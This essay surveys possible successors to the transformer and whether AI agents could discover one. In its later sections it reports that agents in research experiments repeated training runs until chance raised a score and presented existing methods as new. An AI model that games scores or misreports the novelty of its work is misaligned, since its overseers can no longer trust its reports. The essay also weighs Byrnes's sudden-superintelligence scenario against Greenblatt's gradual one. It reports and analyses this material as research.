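Models built entirely from such layers had a poor start. Mamba and StripedHyena drew great attention in December 2023, but according to Interconnects they were awkward to train and performed less well at larger scale. Hybrids, which keep some attention layers, have since spread quickly among models with public weights, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, Moonshot's Kimi Linear, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4. Merrill and colleagues report hybrids with up to 9 billion weights active per token, trained on up to 36 trillion tokens.

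The choice of recurrent layer matters a great deal. In the Olmo team's scaling experiments, a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer did best, followed by a network of Gated DeltaNet layers alone. The standard transformer came third, ahead of both networks that used Mamba 2. Interconnects reports that the gaps held as the models grew. So a network with no ordinary attention can outperform a transformer, at least at the sizes tested. Other controlled comparisons have also been small. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) compares a transformer with six hybrids, using models of 15 million to 104 million weights for its main curves and a few of 477 million as a check.

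If the gap holds steady as models grow, it amounts to a fixed proportional saving. That would move an AGI forecast by months without changing the rate of progress, though the saving is still worth having given what frontier models cost. The Interconnects article guesses that there is about an even chance that one of the three leading closed models already uses recurrent layers. If so, part of the industry has already moved beyond the pure transformer without outsiders noticing a sudden change.

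Developers can make this change without training a new model from scratch. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (November 2026) describes how to convert a pretrained transformer. The developer chooses which layers will keep full attention, replaces the others with linear attention, which needs less compute, and trains the model further to recover lost ability. The bibliography of *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several similar methods. Conversion preserves much of the investment in the original training, which weakens the argument that switching would waste it. It also lets developers add a rival architecture's best feature to the transformer before the rival can displace it.

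One theoretical reason to keep some attention is a proof by Alman and Yu, cited by Dubach, that on certain tasks no alternative whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length can match a transformer. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations of the ordinary exponential time hypothesis. If one of them turned out to be correct, the strong version would also be false, because it implies the ordinary one, and the proof would lose its basis.

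The transformer is absorbing ideas from its rivals, but one of them may still replace it. Attention was first added to recurrent networks, and the transformer then dropped the recurrence. Developers are now adding recurrence back, and in Olmo Hybrid it has already replaced three quarters of the attention layers. The remaining quarter will be harder to replace, because recurrent layers compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary, which is poor at exact recall. Even a complete replacement might fall short of a paradigm shift, because it might leave next-token prediction, the training data and the frozen weights unchanged.

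### Changing what the network predicts

Other rivals change the training task. A diffusion language model starts from a masked or noisy passage and refines all of it over several steps, so it doesn't have to write from left to right. Dubach reports that LLaDA, with 8 billion weights, matched Llama 3 at the same size. It also did better than GPT-4o on reversal tasks, which test whether a model can use a fact in the opposite direction from the one it learned. Google's Gemini Diffusion wrote 1,479 tokens a second. LLaDA is itself a transformer, so its results are evidence for another training method rather than another architecture.

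In LeCun's JEPA, an encoder E turns the visible part of the input, x, into a list of numbers, and another encoder E′ does the same for the hidden part, y. A predictor P then tries to get from one to the other, and training reduces the distance

d(P(E(x)), E′(y)).

In a video of a tree in the wind, a model that predicts pixels has to predict the position of every leaf, but a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) can leave the leaves out of its representation and keep the trunk. Its training method has to prevent the encoders from giving every input the same representation, because that would reduce the prediction error to zero without the model learning anything about the video.

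LeCun wants to combine this kind of learning by observation with a system that acts and learns from the consequences. With an accurate world model, the combined system could simulate actions before taking them. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a robot that ran on V-JEPA 2, a version of the method from Meta, and on command moved objects it had never seen. LeCun left Meta in 2025, and his new company, AMI Labs, is trying to extend the method to planning in general, including abstract goals such as entering a new market.

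So far, planning with world models works only for fairly short and specific tasks. The robot is good evidence that JEPA learns something useful about objects, but it is far from being able to manage a business, and language models are improving at such long tasks. Google DeepMind and other leading companies are also developing world models. If world models succeed, these companies could add them to their existing systems, as they did with recurrent layers.

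### Pathway's BDH-CQ

Pathway, a start-up, is developing a design it calls "post-transformer". In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) describe a model with 150 million weights that uses latent reasoning, meaning it reasons in its internal numbers rather than in written words. They tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

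The model first reads the examples one at a time and updates a memory S after each:

S_t = U(S_{t−1}, D_t),

where D_t is the t-th example. It then sets up a workspace H from the new grid and the finished memory, and improves it over R rounds:

H_{r+1} = F(H_r, S_K),

where K is the number of examples. Only the last state, H_R, becomes an answer. The whole workspace passes from round to round, which avoids the one-token bottleneck of written reasoning. The weights never change during use, so the memory is closer to a context window than to lasting learning.

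BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public puzzles within two attempts, or 29.5 per cent. Each puzzle took about 0.85 seconds on an Nvidia H200 chip and cost $0.0007 at a rental price of $3 an hour. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored 34.2 per cent at its low setting for $0.04 a puzzle, 57 times as much. After OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent, it still cost about 11 times as much as BDH-CQ. The size of that change shows how loosely prices reflect the efficiency of a design.

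The comparison also favours BDH-CQ in other ways. Pathway's *Introducing BDH-CQ* (2026) acknowledges that the model specialises in visual puzzles while its competitors are general-purpose systems. BDH-CQ trained on a large collection of similar puzzles, though not on the examples from the test itself. Its cost covers only chip time, while Luna's is the price customers pay. A transformer of the same size, trained on the same puzzles, would be a fairer comparison. Other tiny specialised networks have done well on ARC too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes competitive results from networks with only 7 million weights, including the Tiny Recursive Model, which scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. However, that model trained on the test puzzles' own examples, whereas BDH-CQ works out each new rule during use.

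Engdahl and colleagues also tested the model's limits. In one experiment, the examples showed it how to sort two to four coloured bars by height. It sorted five bars almost perfectly, but solved only 29 of 36 problems with six bars, 8 of 24 with seven, and 1 of 24 with eight. On another set of eight-bar problems, adding one example with eight bars raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 24. The model's inability to extend a rule more than slightly beyond its examples is a serious weakness in a design meant to reason by repeating a step as often as a problem requires.

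Reviewers from New York University and the Polish AI project Bielik reproduced the main score without access to the weights, but they are co-authors of the paper. Pathway (2026) says that Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer and a backer or adviser of the company, also replicated the result. The score is probably sound, but outsiders can't rebuild the model because Pathway keeps the exact update rules and the training recipe secret.

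Pathway's prospects now depend on how well its design scales. The company reports early experiments in which "transformer-like" scaling laws held from 1 billion to 600 billion weights, while Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes 600 billion as a planned size. If the curve has the same slope as a transformer's, any cost advantage will stay the same as the model grows. Pathway also has much less money than its competitors. Rzeczpospolita's *Więcej inteligencji za mniej. Polacy stworzyli model, która może zmienić wyścig AI* puts its total funding at $30 million, about 6 per cent of what OpenAI reportedly spent on one Orion run. One investor, Jonathan Frankle, has publicly bet that transformers will still lead at the start of 2027. His investment is compatible with that bet, because a new design can be a good investment long before it leads the benchmarks.

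BDH-CQ is also closer to today's methods than its label suggests. The BDH family uses a form of linear attention and runs on ordinary graphics chips. If BDH-CQ succeeded, that would be evidence that latent reasoning works, and developers could also try to add latent reasoning to transformers.

### Learning from experience

Some researchers want to train AI with little or no human text. Go provides a precedent: DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from human games, and a later version reached superhuman strength purely by playing against itself. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could play millions of games and know the result of each. Most work has neither. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, according to Transformer, whereas Florida requires a learner to log 50 hours of practice. Present methods can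 learn from experience, but they need far more of it than a person does.

Jerry Tworek worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI and believed in 2024 that it might produce AGI by 2025. According to *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, he changed his mind when models kept improving on tests without becoming equally reliable in real work. Researchers were training models on tasks much like those used to evaluate them, while real users brought vaguer and less familiar problems. He founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini.

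Tworek sees two ways for today's models to learn after release, and both have serious limits. What a model learns in its context window doesn't last, and fine-tuning the weights takes a lot of data and may damage older skills (catastrophic forgetting). He hopes for a third way, in which the architecture contains a learned procedure for learning. Such a model would select which experiences to keep and connect them with what it had already learned.

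Anil also criticizes the transformer's fixed depth, and he regards written reasoning as a patch for it. He insists that a design has no practical value if it can't run efficiently on real hardware, so the company puts its architecture, training and systems specialists in one team.

The founders list requirements that nobody has yet found a simple and reliable way to meet. They also say the next architecture need not discard the transformer. If they succeed by adding a learning mechanism to a transformer, the result would be on the border between an evolution and a paradigm shift.

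Investors have made a much larger bet on Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which Dubach says is valued at $32 billion, with about 20 employees and no revenue. This counts against the claim that only the present paradigm will attract money, since investors have paid a great deal for research that may lead to a different one. But the valuation reflects their hopes and isn't evidence that the company has found a better design.

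### Altman's bet

Sam Altman is betting on an advance beyond the transformer as large as the transformer itself, even though his money and reputation are tied to the current architecture. Marcus circulated Altman's remark about this in mid-March 2026 in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, and took it as an admission that scaling will not lead to AGI.

The talk appears to be a month older than the headlines. Viewers of the recording heard Altman tell sophomores that they would graduate into a world with AGI. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports the same line from the opening of a student hackathon at Stanford on 14 February. The context undermines Marcus's reading. Altman was answering a question about which undervalued area of research might suddenly take off, and in the same talk he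 predicted AGI within a few years. He bet that a better architecture exists, which doesn't imply that AGI requires one.

He was blunter at a later Stanford event, where he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided". The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* also quotes his view that these models seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgement. His remarks at the two appearances are consistent if he expects the transformer to keep improving until something better comes along.

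If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a second gain as large as the transformer's would equal about ten months of ordinary progress, based on Ho and colleagues' estimate of the transformer's gain. Based on Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, it would equal two and a half years. Such a gain would matter more if it also brought an ability that transformers lack.

### What known rivals can show about an unknown one

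The known rivals make it less plausible that the transformer is the best design available. A model with recurrent layers, small enough for a university to train, needs half the data to reach the same score, and a small company has built a cheap puzzle solver that reasons without words. If modest efforts have found these improvements close to the existing design, designs that differ more from it may offer larger ones. But none of the rivals has shown a general ability that the best transformer-based systems lack, so they give little direct evidence that another design could reach AGI if transformers could not.

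Developers adopted recurrent layers quickly because they could swap them in one at a time and keep their data, chips and training methods. An unforeseen design that fitted into a transformer in the same way could spread within a year or two, and many people would probably call it an improvement to the transformer. Designs that need different data, training methods and chips are the most likely to count as a paradigm shift, but they would probably face all the obstacles to replacing the transformer at once.

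The rivals' failure to replace the transformer is much weaker evidence about designs that nobody has proposed than about the rivals themselves. Known designs are a biased sample of the possible ones, because researchers tend to publish ideas that do well on current benchmarks and run on current chips, and investors prefer founders with a record in current methods. Someone listing the LSTM's rivals in 2016 could have included convolutional networks and various kinds of external memory. They would have listed attention as a useful addition to the LSTM, and probably would have missed a network made of little else. Mamba's early disappointments therefore lower the chances of similar recurrent designs more than those of a learner based on the cortex.

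Secrecy further shortens the list of known rivals. The leading companies don't disclose their architectures, Pathway withholds its equations, and Transformer mentions at least one start-up that won't tell anyone what it is doing. DeepMind's claim that no mature alternative exists could be true of all public designs and still overlook an important secret one.

A rival would have to produce one of two results to change this assessment. It could beat a well-tuned transformer at equal compute on general tasks, with a lead that grows with model size, as the transformer's lead over the LSTM did. Or it could keep learning useful skills for months after release without losing old ones, which would matter even if its benchmark scores were mediocre. Olmo Hybrid has a lead, but it doesn't grow with model size, and BDH-CQ has yet to compete on general tasks.

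## Whether AI systems could find the new design

As far as outsiders know, people devised every rival to the transformer described so far. AI agents, models that write and run code to carry out a task on their own, may soon take over much of this work. They already outperform experts at some kinds of research, but their results depend heavily on how much of the problem people define for them in advance.

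### Searches with fixed options and a fixed score

Autoresearch, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a simple example of automated search. A person supplies code that trains a small transformer and a score, such as the model's error on unfamiliar text. An agent reads the code, makes a change and trains the model briefly. It keeps the change if the score improves, undoes it otherwise, and repeats the process. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, for a total gain of about 11 per cent. A loop like this can't reach a design whose first rough version does worse than the starting point. Karpathy also found agents "cagey" on open-ended ideas.

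Automated search for new architectures is older than language models. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. Their program trained each proposed network and rewarded the controller according to that network's accuracy, so the controller learned to propose networks similar to the most accurate ones. After 12,800 attempts it had an image classifier about as good as the best human designs. In a separate search on text, the method found a recurrent cell that did better than the LSTM. Seven months later, other Google researchers published the transformer, which has no recurrent cell. The search could not have found it, because Zoph and Le's text experiment allowed only recurrent cells.

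Later searches started from the transformer and improved it. In 2021, a Google team searching over low-level programs found Primer, a variant whose two small changes cut the compute needed to train a 500-million-parameter model about fourfold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that saving equals about seven months of progress.

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to rewrite programs. It keeps a population of candidates, prompts the model with some of the best to write a better one, and tests the result automatically. Keeping many candidates makes it less likely to get stuck than if it kept only one. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to multiply small matrices. It also sped up one part of the training of Gemini, the model it runs on, which shortened the whole training run by about 1 per cent. ASI-Arch, also from 2025, applied a similar method to architectures.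 It ran 1,773 experiments and produced 106 designs that its creators considered improvements, all of them versions of linear attention.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, set 18 models to work on the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. In 153 runs of up to eight days, the agents tried to bring a small language model to a set level of error in fewer training steps. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the best claimed result took 2,600, a saving of 21 per cent. The company says that methods found this way may not work at larger scale. Agents can also contribute ideas when there is a clear measure of success. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, agents did better than human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

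A program that can write any code could in principle write any new design, but it can find only designs that its language model proposes and that score well. A score based on short training runs with small text predictors would miss a system that learned continually from its own actions. To find such a system, someone would first have to devise a test for that kind of learning.

### Experiments that leave more of the research to AI

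In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set the problem and the scoring method but let the model choose which experiments to run. They wrote eight new AI research tasks, in areas such as choosing data for pretraining. The model described each experiment in words to a second AI, the same one in every run, which wrote the code, ran it on one Nvidia H100 chip and reported back. This separated judgement about experiments from programming skill. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each task, and the model was compared with the best human attempt at each task.

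Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how long the expert and the model took to reach the same score:

multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. But the quality of their final results, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

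Jaffe and Sherburn counted a solution as an invention if it contained a structural component that was missing from the literature. None of the 540 AI solutions they classified met this test, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their solutions, 72 per cent combined known methods, 20 per cent tuned a known recipe and 8 per cent modified a known component. Nobody has much reason to invent something when they have only forty hours on a single chip. The test might also miss some important discoveries. Attention and most of the transformer's other parts existed before 2017, so a strict judge could classify the transformer as a modification.

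Jaffe and Sherburn also made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method. The multiplier for Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 on these versions, though with only four tasks this could be chance. Anyone looking for a new paradigm would have no ready-made scoring method, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that gave agents more freedom. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline. The researchers compared the results with a recent method developed by humans, which neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol seems to have copied older methods. It achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent before correcting for slower training.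 Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, which is effectively no improvement (Owen, 2026). Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score.

Newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data but still did not match its results. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments. An agent looking for a new design would often have to decide whether to persist with an idea after early failures, without a published paper showing that the idea works.

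In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used human reviewers instead of an automatic score. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 worth of model use, then asked the papers' authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering and proposed directions much like the authors' own. But they rejected those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and left more than half of the money unspent. The reviewers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work, and stronger models have appeared since.

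In all these experiments, people chose the research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own questions within a given area and wrote five papers. AI reviewers judged the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop and rated their novelty and generality low. Anthropic tested the choice of questions directly with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agreed with the proposal marked as better in the benchmark about 77 per cent of the time, and models did worse. However, an exchange about TASTE on the forum LessWrong confirms that the researchers' agreement was better than chance only after they discussed their answers, which the models could not do.

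Agents at OpenAI also do more of the execution than of the planning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. In September OpenAI said that people still set the priorities and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the company's researchers credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining was a partial exception. Specialists there developed some of the ideas with an agent, and one of them said that the agent had suggested important ones. This exception is small but important, because a change of architecture would normally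 begin in pretraining.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides better evidence that AI can find what people have long failed to find. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but in remarks quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz he said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The Riemann hypothesis was one of the hardest problems in mathematics, whereas Terence Tao had earlier described AI's strength in the field as exploring many neglected problems and "knocking off the easiest".

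In 2025 Byrnes had used the problem to argue that something valuable can stay undiscovered despite long effort and a large reward. The proof supports his argument, because 167 years of failure did not mean that a solution was out of reach. It gives less support to his belief that the missing insight about intelligence is fairly simple. The first version of the proof had 17 million lines, and a version with 76,000 lines appeared five days later. Even the shorter version is far longer than the program that trains a transformer, although the size of the reduction shows that the length of a Lean proof is a poor measure of how complicated its ideas are.

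An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may still be unable to find a new design. Mathematicians have known exactly what a proof must establish since Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, but nobody can state in advance what the next design should be. Designs are also harder to test, because a small experiment gives only a rough idea of how a design will perform at full scale, while a proof checker gives a definite answer with little computation.

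An example with invented figures illustrates how much the accuracy of cheap tests matters. Suppose that one in 1,000 proposed designs would beat the transformer at full scale, and that a cheap test passes 80 per cent of the good designs and 5 per cent of the others. About 51 of every 1,000 proposals would pass, but only about one in 63 of these would be good. If each larger trial cost $10 million, the trials needed to find one good design would cost about $630 million. AI that produced proposals ten times as fast would not reduce this cost. If the cheap test passed only 0.5 per cent of the bad designs, the cost would fall to about $70 million.

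AI could therefore help most by predicting which designs will work. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. But each experiment ran on one chip, and it is much harder to predict whether a design's advantage will survive a thousandfold increase in scale.

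### Research tools or discoverers

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes disagrees with the objection that language models will discover the next paradigm themselves. He expects them to help only as research tools, like Google or PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. He adds that he may not care who makes the discovery, because his main concern is what happens after it.

Some people expect AI to discover a new paradigm as research becomes increasingly automated. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Davidson, in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, estimates that fewer than a hundred top human researchers may be behind the biggest innovations in AI today. If AI could match them, a company could run thousands or millions of copies and assign many to ideas that people consider too unlikely to be worth a career.

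Byrnes's comparison with PyTorch has become hard to defend, because AI systems have suggested an important idea to a researcher and outpaced a mathematician on a famous problem, which no software library has done. His prediction about the next paradigm is easier to defend. In June Anthropic said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. People would still have to produce the paradigm shifts. There is also no public example of an AI-designed architecture replacing a human-designed one in leading models.

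If researchers can reach a new paradigm through a series of small improvements, each with a reliable test, AI agents may soon find one faster than people can. But finding one may require persisting for years with an idea that does badly on the usual tests, as researchers did with neural networks. The agents in these experiments are poorly suited to that work, because they optimised the available score or gave up early.

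### Effects on the rate, the discoverer and the warning time

AI could find new designs through recursive improvement, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. A simple model describes the quality of AI software, A, by its rate of change:

dA/dt = kA^p,

where k is a positive constant. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is greater than 1, each improvement speeds up the next so much that A would become infinite within a finite time. Genewein and colleagues point out that physical limits normally flatten such a curve long before then. If p is less than 1, the percentage growth rate falls as improvements get harder to find. A new design could restart growth by raising k or by opening up a new set of possible improvements.

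METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, though the company redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* argues that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. But when Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that better research judgement alone could sustain acceleration rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that skill at choosing problems improves as quickly as skill at choosing experiments.

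Even very fast AI researchers would speed up only part of the search. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole search becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

The table uses this to calculate the chance of at least one new design within five years, given an invented yearly chance of 5 per cent. It sets s to 2 and 20, the ends of a range that Transformer reports for how much automation could speed up AI progress.

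| Share of the search that AI speeds up | That share goes 2 times as fast | That share goes 20 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 23% |
| Half | 29% | 39% |
| Nine tenths | 37% | 83% |

Large test runs are among the work AI speeds up least, because a faster researcher still has to wait for training to finish.

Faster research would also bring AGI closer on the present design, so AI makes a new design more likely to come first only if it speeds up the search for that design more than it speeds up work on the present one. In the 2026 experiments, agents were much better at tuning and combining known methods than at developing new ones, so for now their help probably makes the transformer more likely to reach AGI first. That would change if agents became as good at pursuing unfamiliar ideas as they are at raising a score.

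If AI systems find the new design, they will most likely do so at a leading company. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, and Anthropic had three internal models better than any public one. Byrnes instead expects the breakthrough to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results. Cheap agents would help them too, since 300 runs at TasteVal's average cost would come to about $85,000. A small group could find the design if its advantage appears in small models, but only a large company could easily find it if the advantage requires scale.

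Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says that automated research will take place almost entirely out of public view, so a company could find a new design and begin training it at scale before anyone else knew. OpenAI publishes figures on its agents' work and thinks the law should require all AI labs to do the same, but an agent's success rate on research tasks wouldn't reveal that it had found a new architecture. The company's own staff might also be slow to recognise the discovery. Both models in Epoch AI's experiment presented existing or ineffective methods as new, so staff would have to check every claim of novelty.

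## How quickly a new design could overtake the old

If a better design appears, how much warning people get depends on how quickly it goes from obscurity to outperforming them. Steven Byrnes thinks this could happen within a week and would probably take no more than two years. His critics expect a longer transition, in which people notice and use weaker versions before the strong ones arrive.

### The sudden scenario

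Byrnes published *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025 and added to it in July 2026. "Foom" is an old term for an AI going very quickly from unimpressive to superintelligent. Byrnes defines superintelligence as the ability to figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He gives four estimates, all of which are guesses.

| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Hardware to train and run a human-level system at human speed | About one consumer gaming chip |
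| Research needed to get from "clearly relevant to AGI" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for the same step | 0 to 2 years |
| Arrival | Probably 5 to 25 years after 2025 |

A design becomes "clearly relevant" when it does impressive intellectual work that language models can't do, or when many people expect it to lead to AGI soon. Byrnes thinks most of the work comes before that point, and his estimate of 30 person-years excludes it. Until then the design would resemble probabilistic programming today, which has a few niche uses and some enthusiastic supporters but gets little attention from anyone else. He contrasts his estimate with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

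By the hardware estimate, training would take about 2 × 10^22 operations, or a thousandth of the compute that trained GPT-4. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten Nvidia H100 chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks, which roughly agrees with that estimate. Ten H100s can perform at most about 10^16 operations a second, so the run would take 23 days at full speed and about two months at 40 per cent of it. One commenter on the post estimates that a human lifetime of computation takes 3 × 10^23 operations, 15 times as much, and would cost roughly $200,000, so a small company could afford a run of either size.

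At the low end of the calendar estimate, a single training run would pass both thresholds, perhaps within the same week. At the high end, developers would have time for many runs, because each would be short. Byrnes expects them to have made training fast while the design was still obscure, since nobody would wait a year for a run that a few months of programming could shorten. He also expects few products along the way, because the research would be cheap enough not to depend on revenue and an engineer could achieve more by improving the model than by preparing it for customers.

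Byrnes points out that language models went from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, even though the industry had to build data centres and train a workforce during that time. A new design would require neither, so he doesn't rule out its arrival in 2030. He doubts it will arrive sooner, given how far researchers have got, and he doesn't think anyone can rule out 2050.

### Why so little work might remain

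Byrnes's main reason is that he believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and he takes the human brain as proof that one exists. If a single algorithm accounts for most of what people can do, a team that finds it will have few discoveries left to make.

Byrnes also expects the new design to learn without imitating human text. Imitation gives language models useful abilities early, but he thinks it naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. In pretraining, a language model learns to produce the same remark a human made in the same context, whereas a person who didn't understand the remark would usually ask what it meant. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as the first users of Nicaraguan Sign Language did. A system that learned this way would have to reach human understanding from nothing. Byrnes argues that any obstacle to superintelligence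 would also have stopped it much earlier, before it could use language or do useful intellectual work.

His analogy is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Getting such a program to play as well as a skilled person takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any person takes little more work.

The contrast with language models is less sharp than the analogy suggests, because developers train them with reinforcement learning after they learn to imitate text. AlphaGo learned from human games first and still became better than any person, so a system that starts with imitation can go beyond what people already know, at least where its attempts have a clear score. Artificial systems, like brains, can also invent language. In a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, simulated agents that started without any language developed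 a simple one to cooperate. Their language was far cruder than a human one, and people had designed the tasks that rewarded it.

Byrnes adds that a human-level system could still be improved a lot. Developers could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or copy it and merge what the copies had learned. One objection is that they could make up for a weaker version's faults in the same ways, which would make the rise in capability more gradual. Byrnes replies that a slow rise would require a missing ingredient whose absence let the design do impressive things but kept it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. If developers did get stuck, he expects they could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would become much easier to use once someone understood the brain's method in outline.

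None of this requires AI to improve itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of such a change with a qualitative formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance,

where optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. The writers of *AI 2027* expect improvement to become steadily harder, but they think automated researchers will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes expects a sudden change because he thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone has the right algorithm. Automated research would only shorten a period that was already short.

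### The gradual reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in a comment under the post. He accepts that a much more powerful design may exist, and that it would have plenty of room to improve beyond human level. But he expects its developers to have a weaker version before they find the most efficient form of the algorithm. They could combine this version with language models, so its effects might at first look like a continuation of existing trends.

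He doesn't think a design with a simple core would necessarily be developed quickly. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but developing them took many years of research. The brain also looks far more complex to him than a language model.

Greenblatt expects each level of ability to appear on large clusters of chips well before it appears on small ones. The new design might at first need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at some tasks. He expects someone with a much bigger cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

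According to three estimates listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the compute a language model needs to reach a given result halves every six to eight months. At that rate, closing a thousandfold gap in efficiency would take about ten halvings, or five to seven years. But the rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI found estimates of yearly software progress ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, so closing the gap could take anywhere from just over one year to more than 70 years.

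In his July 2026 addition, Byrnes argues that this history is a poor guide to his scenario. He thinks language models have had a long series of efficiency gains because they rely on huge amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like system wouldn't do. Even if that is true of the finished algorithm, the first working version could be much less efficient. By Byrnes's figures, a version 1,000 times less efficient than the finished one would need 2 × 10^25 operations, as many as GPT-4. Several companies could afford that today, though most university groups could not. If developers scaled up such a version before refining it, events would follow the order Greenblatt expects.

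### Whether the parts are useful on their own

The two men also disagree about whether human text would help the new design. Greenblatt thinks nearly every approach allows developers to mix imitation with reinforcement learning. He argues that people may do little imitation, but would probably perform better if someone could adjust the brain's algorithm and add 10^26 operations of imitation learning on the best data. He expects developers to add imitation to get results earlier, and those results would be weaker.

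Byrnes answers that if someone installed a module in a woman's brain that made her repeat whatever she heard in the same context, it would probably interfere with her understanding. Predicting what another person would say is useful to her, but he regards that as a different process. He also argues that a mixed system that is no better than a language model doesn't contradict him, because his 30 person-years start only when the new design can do something language models can't.

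Greenblatt replies that the name of the process doesn't matter if human data makes the rise smoother. Language models that train on miscellaneous computer code become better at other things, so they do more than repeat what they saw. His argument is the stronger one, because developers could use a language model as the learner's teacher, or let the learner consult one as a tool, without building imitation into the learner itself.

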